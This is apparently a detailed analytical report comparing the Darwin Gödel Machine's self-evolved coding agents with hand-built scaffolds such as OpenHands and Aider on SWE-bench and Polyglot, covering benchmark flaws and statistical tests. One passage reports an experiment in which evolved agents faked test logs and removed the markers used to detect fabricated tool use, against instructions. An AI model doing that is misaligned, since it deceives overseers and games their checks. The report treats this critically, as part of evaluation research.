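# Self-improving coding agents compared with hand-built scaffolds on the same base model

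## Scaffolds, benchmarks and what a same-model comparison must hold fixed

A coding agent is a program that uses a language model to repair or extend software. It receives a bug report or feature request and a copy of the code, looks through the files, edits some of them, runs the result and returns a patch (a list of changed lines). The agent consists of the language model, called the base model, and a scaffold. The base model's weights stay fixed throughout. The scaffold, which some papers call a harness, is the code around the model: its prompts, its tools, the loop that calls it repeatedly, and any fixed order of work.

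Until about 2025, people wrote almost every scaffold by hand. Since then, several research groups have let agents edit agent code, including their own, and have used programming benchmarks to decide which edits to build on. In this report, an evolved agent is one produced by this process, and a hand-built agent is one that people designed. Papers on evolved agents usually compare them with hand-built agents such as OpenHands, SWE-agent and Aider, often on the same base model. Using the same model is meant to isolate the scaffold's effect on scores, but much else can differ between the two sides, and on a benchmark of a few hundred tasks, chance alone can produce a gap of several points.

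### One bug fix, step by step

*SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) includes part of a real run and describes the pattern most runs follow. Together, these show roughly how a bug fix proceeds. The scaffold sends the base model a prompt with the bug report, some instructions and a list of commands. The model replies in text with a short thought and one command. The scaffold executes the command, adds the output to the conversation and calls the model again.

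The model usually starts by writing and running a small script that reproduces the bug, or by searching the repository for names in the bug report. In the printed run, the model traces the bug to diophantine.py, a 3,093-line file whose code sorts equations into types. The scaffold displays part of the file with line numbers. Around line 404, the code assigns some equations of degree above three to a type after checking only their coefficients. The model writes that the code should also check that all the powers are the same, and issues a command to replace lines 404 to 407. The scaffold makes the replacement and runs a syntax checker. If the checker had found a serious error, the scaffold would have discarded the edit and shown the model why. In a typical run, the model then reruns its script, perhaps edits again, and submits. Successful runs took a median of 12 steps and cost a median of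 $1.21.

In such a run, the model only reads and writes text. People decided how many lines it sees at once, whether edits with syntax errors are accepted, and how much of the history stays in view (SWE-agent shortens every output older than the last five to a single line). These decisions affect scores. With GPT-4 Turbo as the base model on 300 tasks, SWE-agent solved 18.0%, an agent with only a Linux shell solved 11.0%, and a pipeline that retrieved files and asked for a patch in a single step solved 2.7%. SWE-agent solved 10.3% without its editing command and 15.0% without its syntax check. With a search tool modelled on those in human code editors, it solved 12.0%, compared with 15.7% with no special search tool, because the model stepped through every match and used up its budget.

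Yang and colleagues report a gain of 10.7 points over the plain shell in their introduction, while the scores above give a gain of 7.0. Both figures are correct, but the larger one uses a baseline shell agent whose prompt had no worked demonstration, and which solved 7.3% of the tasks. Changing the baseline therefore increased the gain by about half, even though the model and the tasks stayed the same.

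### Four hand-built agents

Aider is the least autonomous of the hand-built agents considered here. A person at a terminal asks for a change, the model replies with edits, and Aider applies them. The model does little exploring of its own, so Aider gives it a map of the repository in advance. To build it, Aider (2023) treats each source file as a node in a graph, draws edges between files that depend on each other, and ranks the contents to pick out the classes and functions that other code refers to most. The default allowance for the map is about 1,000 tokens. Aider also specifies the format of the model's edits. Aider's *Editing format* describes a "whole" format, in which the model returns complete files, and diff formats, in which it returns only the changes. The whole format is easy for the model but uses many tokens. Aider's developers choose a format for each popular model, so even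 this modest scaffold is partly tuned by hand to particular base models.

OpenHands (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) sits near the other end. It is a general agent that acts by writing code. At each step, the model receives a running record of actions and results, and can then issue a shell command, run Python or control a web browser inside an isolated container. The agent can also delegate subtasks to other agents, such as one that specializes in browsing. Bug fixing is only one of its uses, and Wang and colleagues connected it to 15 benchmarks. Its file-editing functions are adapted from SWE-agent and Aider, so the hand-built agents are not independent attempts at the same problem. OpenHands changed constantly and had more than 188 contributors by the time of the paper, so a comparison with it means little without a version and a date.

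SWE-agent, from Princeton, is the specialized scaffold. Its designers gave the model a small set of purpose-made commands: a viewer that shows at most 100 lines, a search that returns at most 50 results and suggests a narrower query if there are more, and the line editor with its syntax check. The designers too searched for a better design, reading runs on development tasks to diagnose failures themselves, changing the tools, and sweeping over the remaining settings.

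mini-SWE-agent drops nearly all of this. It has about 100 lines of code and one tool, the bash shell. Each command runs as a separate process, so only changes to files carry over to the next, and the model sees the plain conversation history. The README of *mini-SWE-agent* recommends it as a baseline that keeps the focus on the model rather than the scaffold. SWE-bench runs every model through it on one of its leaderboards for the same reason. Willison points out that because this leaderboard uses the same prompt for every model, it compares models fairly but does not measure the quality of scaffolds.

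Scores from mini-SWE-agent also show how much the base model matters. *Live-SWE-agent* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists SWE-bench Verified scores for the same 100-line scaffold of 59.8% with GPT-5 mini, 65.0% with GPT-5, 70.6% with Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 74.2% with Gemini 3 Pro. Changing only the model therefore moves the score by up to 14 points, twice what SWE-agent's tools added to the shell in 2024. If an evolved agent runs on a newer model than the agent it is compared with, its whole lead could come from the model.

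### Agents that edit their own code

Self-improvement systems automate the work that SWE-agent's designers did by hand. A run begins with an agent that people wrote. A control program picks an agent from the archive, the stored collection of versions so far, and gives it its own source code as the repository to work on. The agent edits the code to make a proposed improvement, such as adding a tool that shows part of a file or retrying when a patch comes out empty. A model usually derives the proposal from logs of failed runs. The edited copy, called the child, then attempts a set of benchmark tasks, and the control program keeps or discards it based on the results. After a fixed number of rounds, or once a fixed budget is spent, the researchers report the best agent found.

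Self-improving systems differ in which new versions of the agent they keep. A strict rule keeps only those that beat the best version so far. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) keeps any version that runs and can still edit code, since a mediocre version may turn out to be a step towards a good one. In both cases, "self-improving" means that the software around the base model gets better while the model's weights stay fixed. Benchmark scores are the evidence of improvement at every round, so flaws in the benchmark can carry over into the final agent.

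### The benchmarks and their defects

SWE-bench takes its tasks from real bug reports and change requests in 12 open-source Python projects. The agent receives the text of the report and the code as it stood before the human fix, but not the tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes two sets of tests: those that fail on the old code and should pass after a correct fix, and those that passed before and should still pass. A task counts as solved only if every test passes, and the resolve rate is the share of tasks solved.

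The full SWE-bench set has 2,294 tasks and is expensive to run, so most comparisons use a subset. SWE-bench Lite has 300 tasks, mostly self-contained bug fixes. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks. OpenAI produced it in 2024 by having three software engineers review each of 1,699 tasks and dropping those with vague descriptions or unsuitable tests.

The review left in many bad tasks, some with tests that are too weak. Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *UTBoost*, generated extra tests and found 23 tasks in Lite and 26 in Verified whose original tests let wrong patches through. In one task, the agent must make a curve-fitting function handle missing data in either of two inputs, but the original test covers only the case where both inputs have gaps. A patch from an IBM agent passed that test but failed when only one input had a gap. Yu and colleagues also found grading errors caused by a faulty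 log reader in the scoring code. Including these, 345 wrong patches had received a passing grade across the two sets. Entries on the leaderboards have such close scores that a few wrongly graded tasks can reorder them, and correcting the errors changed the rank of 40.9% of entries on Lite and 24.4% on Verified.

Other tasks have tests that are too strict. OpenAI audited 138 Verified tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. One task's tests import a function called get_annotation, a name that isn't in the task description, so a correct solution that uses any other name fails. OpenAI picked the audited tasks for being hard, so the 59.4% doesn't represent the whole benchmark. Still, the roughly 82 faulty tasks make up 16% of the benchmark, well above the earlier error-rate estimate of 5–10% given in Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*.

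The third defect is that fixes leak into training data, because the projects and their fixes are public and model developers train on public code. OpenAI used one model to probe others for memorized details and found them in GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5.2 reproduced one fix from a fragment of the task description, and Gemini 3 Flash reproduced another from the task's identifier alone.

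Some of these problems cancel out when both agents use the same base model. Both have access to the same memorized fixes, and both fail the tasks that nobody could pass from the description. The effect of selecting agents by their test results cancels less completely. After dozens of rounds of selection, an agent may have acquired habits that get patches past weak tests, or prompts that happen to elicit memorized fixes. Hand-built agents whose designers watched the same benchmark probably have a little of this too, but resolve rates don't show how much.

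A patch that passes the tests is not necessarily good enough to merge. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects reviewed 296 patches from AI agents without knowing who or what had written them. The maintainers also rejected about a third of the original human patches, so METR adjusted the results to account for that. After the adjustment, the share of agent patches they would have merged was still 24 percentage points lower than the share that passed the tests. METR attributes this partly to agents getting no feedback and no chance to revise. A higher resolve rate is therefore only a loose indicator that an agent writes more patches a project would want.

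Polyglot, the other common benchmark in this literature, comes from Aider's developer. It has 225 exercises in C++, Go, Java, JavaScript, Python and Rust from Exercism, a site that teaches programming. According to LLM Stats' *Aider-Polyglot Edit*, an exercise qualified if no more than three of seven leading models could solve it. Most tasks involve writing one file from scratch and require far less searching through a repository than SWE-bench tasks do. Epoch AI's *Aider Polyglot* says the model gets two attempts and sees the test results if the first fails. The leaderboard therefore reports pass@2, which counts success on either attempt, whereas pass@1 counts only the first. Zhang and colleagues consider Polyglot less likely than SWE-bench to be in the training data because fewer people use it. This is a plausible inference, not a measurement, and the exercises come from a public website.

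By late 2026 all three sets are poor guides to the best models. OpenAI stopped reporting Verified in February 2026, Epoch AI now labels it "Flawed", and a co-creator of SWE-bench, writing on Hacker News, called it saturated at 93.9%. LLM Stats' *Aider-Polyglot* lists GPT-5 at 88.0% on Polyglot, whose designer had aimed for top scores between 5% and 50%. OpenAI's suggested replacement for Verified, SWE-Bench Pro, lasted five months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimates that about 30% of Pro's tasks are broken. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, complains that OpenAI did not publish its verdict on each task. Without those verdicts, outsiders cannot remove the bad tasks and rescore old results. Saturation is a problem for ranking the models of late 2026, but agents on 2024 or 2025 models that solve between 20% and 75% of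 the tasks still leave room for differences between scaffolds to show.

### What can differ between two agents on one model

- The model version and its reasoning setting. Two agents can both run on "GPT-5" with very different allowances for thinking. Princeton HAL's *SWE-bench Verified Mini* lists scaffold and model separately and, for reasoning models from companies other than OpenAI, fixes the allowance at 1,024, 2,048 or 4,096 tokens.
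- The per-task budget. SWE-agent stopped at $4 a task in its original tests, while mini-SWE-agent by default stops at $3 or 250 steps. Yang and colleagues doubted that more money would have helped much, since 93% of the solved tasks finished within the budget. That was GPT-4 Turbo, and it need not hold for models that make good use of long runs.
- The search budget, meaning everything spent on producing and testing agent versions before the final one. Xia and colleagues put a single Darwin Gödel Machine run on SWE-bench at around $22,000. People's working hours are the equivalent on the hand-built side, and papers rarely count them.
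- Helper models, which diagnose failures or write the scaffold changes but do not sit the test. In the Darwin Gödel Machine's Polyglot experiment o3-mini solved the tasks and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rewrote the scaffold. The final agent ran on o3-mini, but a different model had designed it.
- The starting agent. A bare one leaves a lot of easy improvements to find. A large gain over the start is compatible with a final agent that merely catches up with what people had already built.
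- The task subset. Developers have reported "SWE-bench Verified" scores on 477, 484, 489 and 500 tasks. Epoch AI, which leaves out 16, calculated that this could shift a score by 3.2 points at the very most, and found a shift of 0.1 for GPT-5 mini. Subsets of 50 or 60 tasks are another matter.
- The number of attempts, as with pass@1 and pass@2 on Polyglot. An agent that writes several patches and picks one has also had several attempts, even if it submits only once.

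The test environment can also affect scores. Epoch AI cuts off network access and deletes all project history after the date of the bug report, because otherwise an agent could look up the human fix. In February 2026 it changed its scaffold, environments and token limits together, and the scores of the models it retested rose significantly, but nobody can tell how much each change contributed. The same problem arises whenever an evolved agent and the hand-built scaffold it is compared with differ in more than one respect.

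### How large a gap has to be

Even when the settings match, a score is an estimate from a limited number of tasks. If the tasks are random draws from a large pool of similar ones, and the agent would solve a share p of that pool, the standard error of its score on n tasks is √(p(1 − p)/n). This error is largest at p = 0.5, and halving it takes four times as many tasks. When two agents near 50% are scored on separate samples of n tasks each, the standard error of the gap between them is about √2 times that of either score.

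| Tasks | Standard error of one score | Standard error of the gap | Gap that chance exceeds 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 6.5 points | 9.1 points | 17.9 points |
| 200 | 3.5 | 5.0 | 9.8 |
| 225 (Polyglot) | 3.3 | 4.7 | 9.2 |
| 300 (Lite) | 2.9 | 4.1 | 8.0 |
| 500 (Verified) | 2.2 | 3.2 | 6.2 |

A ten-point lead on 60 tasks is therefore weak evidence. The calculation also assumes that the researchers chose the agent before scoring it. If they report the best of many versions on the same tasks they used to choose it, selection bias inflates the score, and the formula doesn't account for that.

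The last column is too pessimistic when both agents attempt the same tasks, as they usually do. Much of the error in a single score arises because some samples of tasks are easier than others. Two agents tested on the same sample share this error, and they tend to have even more in common if they use the same base model, since many tasks are easy for the model under any scaffold and many are out of its reach. Tasks that both solve or both fail don't help show which agent is better, so a paired test, typically McNemar's, drops them. If only agent A solves b tasks and only agent B solves c, the test checks whether b and c differ by more than the numbers of heads and tails would in b + c tosses of a fair coin. The gap in standard errors is (c − b)/√(b + c).

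In an invented example with 200 tasks, agent A solves 100 and agent B solves 114, a gap of seven percentage points. If the scores are treated as separate samples, they are 1.4 standard errors apart, which is weak evidence of a difference. But suppose both agents solved 92 of the tasks, A alone solved 8 and B alone solved 22. A paired test uses only the 30 tasks on which the agents differ, and the gap becomes 14/√30, or about 2.6 standard errors. Thirty flips of a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven less than 2% of the time. If the two agents' successes had been unrelated, A alone would have solved about 43 tasks and B alone about 57, and the paired test would also have given 1.4 standard errors. The more the agents tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks, the more sensitive the paired test is.

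Some disagreement between agents is just noise from one run to the next. When Yang and colleagues ran SWE-agent six times on Lite, the overall score changed little, but the outcomes on individual tasks changed considerably. Two copies of the same agent would also disagree, but their disagreements would split about evenly, as the test's coin-flip model assumes. The test needs the result for each task, not just an overall percentage. The material for this is public for many hand-built agents, and Yu and colleagues took their patches from SWE-bench's repository of leaderboard submissions. Releasing task-by-task results for an evolved agent on the same benchmark would make the paired test possible.

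## The Darwin Gödel Machine against OpenHands on SWE-bench Verified

In April 2025, Zhang and colleagues compared the best agent from a Darwin Gödel Machine run with OpenHands, a leading open-source agent built by people, on 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Both agents ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New), which Anthropic released in October 2024. The evolved agent solved 50.0% of the tasks, up from 20.0% at the start of the run, and OpenHands solved 51.0%. How much of this gain came from self-improvement depends on how the search worked and what help it had.

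### One round of the search

The run starts with an archive that contains one agent, a simple one with a bash shell and a tool for viewing and overwriting whole files. In each round, the control program picks a parent from the archive by a weighted lottery. Suppose an agent has solved a share α of its benchmark tasks and has n children that can still edit code. Its weight is s × 1/(1 + n), where

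s = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5)))

and its chance of selection is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights in the archive. The first factor, s, is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve with its midpoint at a score of 50%. Below the midpoint, ten more points of score roughly double the weight: s is 0.05 for an agent at 20%, 0.12 at 30%, 0.27 at 40% and 0.50 at 50%. The second factor shifts the search away from agents that already have many working children. An agent at 50% with nine such children has almost the same weight as an agent at 20% with none. No weight falls to zero, so the search can always go back to an old, weak version and branch off from there.

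The helper model, OpenAI's o1, then receives the parent's source code and the record of a task that the parent failed: the bug report, the log of the run, the patch, and the benchmark's hidden tests and their results. It summarizes what went wrong, lists possible improvements, chooses one and writes it up as a GitHub issue. In the prompt, the researchers ask for improvements to general coding ability and rule out any that apply only to one bug report or repository. They also give o1 some advice, for example that the agent is good at choosing tools, so the workflow should not force it to use a particular one.

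The parent agent receives this issue as an ordinary coding task, with its own source code as the repository. Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) does the editing, as it does in the benchmark tests. Modifying an agent is the same kind of task as fixing a bug in someone else's project, so Zhang and colleagues assume that an agent that gets better at SWE-bench also gets better at modifying itself.

Each child first attempted 10 tasks, mainly to show that it could still edit code. About half could, and these entered the archive whatever their score and attempted another 50 tasks. A child that solved more than 40% of these 60 tasks and ranked among the top two in the archive then attempted 140 more, for a total of 200. Testing in stages saved money, because running one agent on 60 tasks cost about $350. The run produced 80 new agents, two at a time, and took about two weeks.

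The agents could not change the archive, the lottery or the testing stages. People designed these parts, and they stayed fixed throughout the run.

### What the search changed

Zhang and colleagues print the six code changes that lead from the starting agent to the best one. The first makes the agent start again if its finished patch is empty or modifies only test files, up to a total of three attempts. The next two improve the editing tool. The model can now view a range of lines, and it edits a file by replacing one exact piece of text with another, where before it had to write out the whole file. The fourth summarizes all but the two most recent messages when a conversation grows too long for the model.

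The last two changes make the agent write up to three patches and choose among them. It runs the repository's existing tests on each patch and includes the earlier patches and their test results as context for later attempts. It submits the patch with the best test score, and if several tie, a model picks one. The search built this workflow around two functions that the starting agent already imports in the printed code, one called score_tie_breaker and another that scores test reports.

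On the path to the best agent, the children produced in rounds 4 and 56 scored lower than their parents, yet their descendants later beat every earlier agent. Zhang and colleagues take this as support for keeping weaker agents in the archive. It may be, but a score on 60 tasks has a standard error of about six percentage points, so a child that scored slightly below its parent may have been just as good.

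### 100 tasks against 102

The Darwin Gödel Machine was compared with OpenHands running version 2.1 of its CodeAct agent. On April 16, 2025, this was the highest-scoring open-source entry on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard among those whose results the SWE-bench team had reproduced. Neubig and Wang (2024) had announced its score of 53% on all 500 tasks five and a half months earlier, in *OpenHands CodeAct 2.1*.

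OpenHands was a demanding choice for the comparison. *Satori-SWE* (2025), a paper about a smaller coding model, lists scores for four hand-built agents with Claude 3.5 Sonnet: 33.6% for SWE-agent, 46.2% for AutoCodeRover, 50.8% for Agentless and 53.0% for OpenHands. The Darwin Gödel Machine's 50.0% would have looked like a 16-point win over SWE-agent. Some of that lead might have come from the model, since there were two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the list does not distinguish them. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing their agent with OpenHands on the same October version.

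They also recalculated the OpenHands score on the 200 tasks that the evolved agent had attempted. OpenHands solved 102 of those tasks and 265 of the full 500, and the evolved agent solved 100 of the 200. If the two scores came from separate samples, the standard error of the 1-point gap would be 5 points, and the 95% range for the true difference would run from the evolved agent being about 11 points worse to about 9 points better.

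A paired test would narrow that range but could not show that either agent is better. With a difference of two tasks, the gap in standard errors is 2/√(b + c), where b + c is the number of tasks on which the agents disagreed. Even if they disagreed on only two tasks, the gap would be just 1.4 standard errors. If they disagreed on 40, the range would run from about 7 points worse to 5 points better. It should be possible to find out how many tasks they actually disagreed on. The traces and task-by-task outcomes of the 107 leaderboard systems used in *Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces* (Johnson and Helm, 2026) are public, and Zhang and colleagues have released the model logs from their experiments.

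Zhang and colleagues call the two agents comparable, and the scores support that to within 5 to 10 points. The evolved agent's 50.0% is more likely to be too high than too low because of selection bias. It is the best result among many versions, and the search used these same tasks to choose between them.

The 200 tasks also come from only three of SWE-bench's 12 projects. In the published lists, 153 are from Django, a web framework, 25 are from Sphinx, a documentation generator, and 22 are from Astropy, an astronomy library. The first 60 tasks, which every working child attempted, include none from Astropy. OpenHands solved 163 of the 300 tasks outside the set, or 54.3%, so the 200 were slightly harder for it than the rest. For the evolved agent, Zhang and colleagues report only the score on the 200. Running the finished agent on the other 300 would have given a score on tasks that had no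 part in its selection. At $350 per 60 tasks, this would have cost about $1,750, or perhaps more because the final agent is expensive to run, which is a small addition to a search budget of $22,000.

### Help from o1 and the hidden tests

Both agents used the same model version and attempted the same 200 tasks, and the same tests graded their patches. The people or models designing the agents had different help available.

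o1 chose what to improve in every round. Zhang and colleagues used it because they found it better at reasoning than the other models available to them. They say that nothing fundamental prevents the agent from diagnosing its own failures, which is plausible, but their SWE-bench run did not test it. The 50.0% therefore belongs to a search in which one model proposed the changes and another wrote them. This weakens the claim of self-improvement more than it weakens the comparison with OpenHands, whose developers could also ask any model for advice.

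The Darwin Gödel Machine's agent may also have used a second model during the tests themselves. Zhang and colleagues write that the improved workflow uses "another FM" (foundation model) to judge the candidate patches, which could mean a separate call to Claude or a different model. A separate call seems more likely, because their table of settings lists only Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) for testing on SWE-bench. If the judge was a different model, the two agents did not have quite the same base model even while solving the tasks.

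The hidden tests are a more serious concern. An agent has no access to them while it works on a task, but o1 had access when it diagnosed failures, and the tasks it diagnosed belong to the set that produced the final score. SWE-agent's designers also studied failed runs, but on development tasks. In the crudest case, answers to particular tasks could end up in the agent's code. Zhang and colleagues raise this possibility, and they checked the logs and code changes by hand and found no sign of solutions written for specific tests. The six printed changes support this finding, since none mentions a benchmark task or any of the three projects.

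Manual inspection is less likely to catch a change that looks general but happens to suit the tasks in the search. The patch check may be an example. It recognizes a test file by a path that begins with "tests/" or "test_", or ends with "_test.py". This works for Django and Sphinx, which keep their tests in a top-level folder called tests. Astropy keeps its tests in folders inside the package, so the check would mistake them for ordinary source files. Claude probably wrote a simple rule without accounting for other layouts, but the 60 tasks that every working child attempted could not have exposed the mistake because they come only from Django and Sphinx.

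There is also evidence that the system will cheat on a measure when it can. *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, a blog post from Sakana AI, where three of the paper's authors work, describes a separate experiment on the agent's habit of inventing output from tools it had never run. In one case the agent had written a fake log of passing tests. The researchers scored the system on avoiding this, using markers that showed when the agent had really used a tool. Some versions removed the markers, against explicit instructions, and one of these got a perfect score. The same trick would not work on SWE-bench, which runs its own tests on the submitted patch. Still, the episode is a reason to trust scores on unseen tasks more than a manual review of the code.

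Zhang and colleagues also argue against overfitting on the grounds that the gains transfer to other models and other tasks. The transfer between models is not evidence against overfitting, because it was measured on the same 200 tasks, and an agent fitted to those tasks could keep its advantage when the model changes. Transfer to another benchmark is much better evidence. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, against 14.2% for the starting agent, although the search never used a Polyglot task. At least some of what the search found is therefore useful elsewhere. An agent evolved on Polyglot scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, against 20.0% for the starting agent, a gain of about one standard error if both attempted the 200 tasks. These results compare evolved agents only with a simple starting agent, so they do not show whether the agent evolved on SWE-bench would match OpenHands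 on new repositories.

### The cost of the search and of each task

Zhang and colleagues estimate that the SWE-bench run cost about $22,000. They argue that a fair comparison should also count the cost of the labor behind hand-built agents, since many leading entries on the leaderboard come from companies that employ full-time researchers and engineers. They suggest that building an agent through a search that needs no human intervention could be cheaper than paying those salaries.

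This argument is reasonable, but it lacks a complete figure for either side. Neubig and Wang list only three changes behind CodeAct 2.1: a more precise way for the model to call functions, the switch to the new Claude model, and fixes that made it easier to move around directories. But those changes built on earlier work by many contributors, and OpenHands does much more than fix bugs in Python projects, so it is unclear how much of that work should count toward the effort behind its SWE-bench score. The $22,000 also leaves out human work. People wrote the starting agent and the prompt for o1, and chose the lottery's settings and the 40% threshold after preliminary runs.

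The finished agent also costs more to run than the starting agent. It may attempt a task three times before submitting, and it runs the repository's tests after each valid attempt. Zhang and colleagues report that better agents generally cost more per task, although some expensive ones did worse than cheaper ones. Neubig and Wang describe CodeAct 2.1 as a single agent and don't mention a step for choosing among several patches. If OpenHands made one attempt per task, the near-tie is between one attempt by the hand-built agent and the best of up to three by the evolved agent.

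Extra attempts are a legitimate improvement that benefits anyone who uses the evolved agent, but they are also easy to add to a hand-built agent. Testing which scaffold gets more from the same model at the same cost would require giving OpenHands the same number of attempts and a similar way of choosing among them.

### How much self-modification could account for

The rise from 20.0% to 50.0% is the result of the whole search. A control experiment gives an idea of how much of it could come from agents modifying themselves. Zhang and colleagues kept the archive and the other parts of the search but had the starting agent make every edit, so improved versions still accumulated but never did any editing. The best agent from this run scored 39.0%.

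A search with an editor that never improved therefore gained 19 of the 30 points. Self-modification could account for at most the other 11, or 22 of the 200 tasks. That gap is about 2.2 standard errors if the scores are independent samples. The standard error accounts for chance in which tasks were selected but not for variation between searches, and each score comes from a single SWE-bench run. The researchers repeated the full search only on Polyglot, where it is much cheaper.

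The two searches also had different budgets. The control run cost about $10,000, less than half as much as the full search, and most of the difference probably went on testing. In the full search, 51.3% of the new agents (41 of 80) could still edit code, compared with 32.5% (26 of 80) in the control. At $350 each, testing them on 60 tasks would have cost about $14,400 and $9,100. Zhang and colleagues see the higher share of working agents as a benefit of self-improvement, which it may well be, but it also gave the full search 15 more candidates to choose from. With another $12,000, the fixed editor might have closed part of the gap, although its gains had tapered off early in the run.

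Another control makes it hard to credit self-modification alone with the 11 points. The agents still modified themselves, but the program running the search always chose the highest-scoring agent as the parent. This run scored 39.7%, almost the same as the run with the lottery and a fixed editor. Taken at face value, these single runs suggest that self-modification helped only when the search also explored agents that were not yet the best.

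### The evolved agent on Claude 3.7 Sonnet

Zhang and colleagues also ran the finished agent on other base models, without further search. With o3-mini, it solved 33.0% of the 200 tasks, compared with 23.0% for the starting agent. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the successor to the model used in the search, the finished agent solved 59.5% and the starting agent 19.0%.

The second gain is so large partly because the starting agent did slightly worse with the newer model than with the old one, while hand-built agents using the newer model did far better than the starting agent. *SWE-smith* (2025), a paper on producing training tasks for coding agents, reports 58.2% for SWE-agent on all 500 tasks, and *Satori-SWE* lists the same figure. The task sets differ, so the comparison is approximate, but around 39 of the 40.5 points only bring the evolved agent up to SWE-agent's level.

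*SOTA on SWE-Bench Verified with Inference-Time Scaling and Critic Model* (Wang, 2025) reports the OpenHands results on this model, also for all 500 tasks.

| Agent on Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Tasks | Attempts per task | Resolve rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 200 | 1 | 19.0% |
| Evolved agent | 200 | up to 3, with one chosen | 59.5% |
| SWE-agent | 500 | not stated | 58.2% |
| OpenHands | 500 | 1 | 60.6% |
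| OpenHands with a critic model | 500 | 5, with one chosen | 66.4% |

The evolved agent scores 1.3 points higher than SWE-agent and 1.1 points lower than OpenHands with one attempt. Each gap has a standard error of about 4 points, so the scores are too close to rank the three agents. The different task sets add a little more uncertainty. On the older model, OpenHands scored 2 points lower on the 200 tasks than on the full 500. A similar drop on this model would put OpenHands slightly below the evolved agent, but the evolved agent had an advantage on those 200 tasks because the search that produced it used them.

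The evolved agent makes several attempts at each task, so the OpenHands result with five attempts is a closer comparison. Wang ran OpenHands several times on each task, and a critic helped choose which patch to submit. The critic was a version of Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B that the OpenHands team had trained to predict whether a patch is good. The score rose in proportion to the logarithm of the number of attempts, from 60.6% with one to 66.4% with five. On that curve, three attempts would give about 64.6%, which is 5 points more than the evolved agent, or 1.2 standard errors. This is weak evidence that OpenHands was better when both could try several times. The critic also gave OpenHands the help of a second model, so the comparison isn't purely between scaffolds. Wang published these results on April 17, 2025, the day after Zhang and colleagues took the score for their comparison from the leaderboard.

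## The Darwin Gödel Machine against Aider on Polyglot

Zhang and colleagues also ran the Darwin Gödel Machine on Polyglot, a set of 225 programming exercises from Aider's developer, and compared the best agent with Aider. They report that this agent "far surpasses" Aider, whereas on SWE-bench the result was a near-tie with OpenHands. Each agent had one try at a task. Aider's leaderboard allows a second try after the model has seen which tests failed, which probably raises Aider's score by more than the evolved agent's lead.

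### Why Aider was the opponent

Aider is popular, open source and able to work in many programming languages, and its developer also built the Polyglot benchmark. Zhang and colleagues add that people had developed Aider and tested it against Polyglot for more than a year. If so, the evolved agent beat a hand-built tool on a benchmark that tool had long been tested against.

Polyglot is younger than that. The paper's reference list dates the benchmark's announcement to December 21, 2024, about four months before the comparison. Aider is older, but it was tested on other exercises before then. Its developer also uses Polyglot mainly to rank models, with much the same scaffold for each. Aider probably had some advantage, but a smaller one than a year of tuning on these tasks would have given it.

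### A search with two models

The search worked as it did on SWE-bench, with o1 proposing the changes and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) editing the agents' code. But the agents solved the exercises with o3-mini, a small reasoning model that OpenAI released in January 2025. Zhang and colleagues chose o3-mini for speed and to avoid the rate limits on Claude. Testing an agent on 60 tasks cost about $5, compared with $350 on SWE-bench, so testing all 80 new agents would have cost at most $400.

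As on SWE-bench, agents that passed a 10-task check attempted 50 more tasks. On those 50, the starting agent solved 7 (14.0%) and the best evolved agent solved 19 (38.0%). The researchers then ran both agents on the full benchmark, where the starting agent solved 32 of the 225 tasks (14.2%) and the evolved agent solved 69 (30.7%).

The full benchmark gives the better estimate because most of its tasks were not used to choose the agent. The starting agent did equally well on both sets, while the evolved agent scored 7 points lower on the full benchmark. Selection bias would produce this pattern, but so could chance, because a score on 50 tasks has a standard error of about 7 points. On the full benchmark, the evolved agent's score is more than double the starting agent's and the gap is more than four standard errors, so the improvement with o3-mini is real.

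Zhang and colleagues ran the whole search three times. The best agents averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. If each score came from 50 tasks, the only scores that fit that mean and deviation are 38%, 42% and 42%, so the run they describe in detail was probably the weakest of the three. The search seems to find a better agent reliably, but selection bias probably inflates all three scores, as it seems to have done with the 38.0%.

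All three controls scored lower than the full search. Always choosing the highest-scoring agent as the parent gave 30.0%, and keeping only the latest working agent gave 14.0%, no better than the starting agent. When the starting agent made every edit, the best agent reached 28.0%. It solved 7 more tasks than the starting agent, compared with 12 more for the full search. That five-task difference is about one standard error if the scores are independent samples. The repeated runs make chance a less likely explanation, since every full search beat this control by at least 10 points, but the paper reports only one run of each control.

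### What the evolved agent does

The starting agent submits whatever code o3-mini leaves behind. The evolved agent adds a loop around this:

1. o3-mini works on the exercise until it stops.
2. The scaffold runs the usual test command for the programming language and records the results.
3. If the tests fail, the scaffold restores the original code and starts a new attempt, with a summary of the earlier results in the prompt.
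4. After at most three attempts, it submits one whose tests passed, or else the last one.

The agent never sees the results of the hidden tests, so this loop must use different tests, presumably written by o3-mini itself. A later change makes the summary more detailed. For Python, JavaScript and Rust, it lists which tests passed or failed, and for the other languages it mostly gives counts of words such as "PASS" and "FAIL". The prompt also offers advice, such as undoing some of the changes if an attempt passed fewer tests than the one before.

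The search also gave the editing tool the same two improvements as on SWE-bench, viewing a range of lines and replacing one exact piece of text, and added commands to insert text at a given line and undo an edit. A later revision introduced a bug in the insert command, which now places text after the given line and accepts no line number below 1. As a result, o3-mini can no longer use it to add text above the first line of an existing file. The other editing commands can still do this, which may be why the bug didn't show up in the benchmark scores.

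### One try and two tries

Aider's second try on the leaderboard also uses test results, but from the hidden tests. The retry message, which Epoch AI reproduces, tells the model that the tests are correct and that it shouldn't try to change them.

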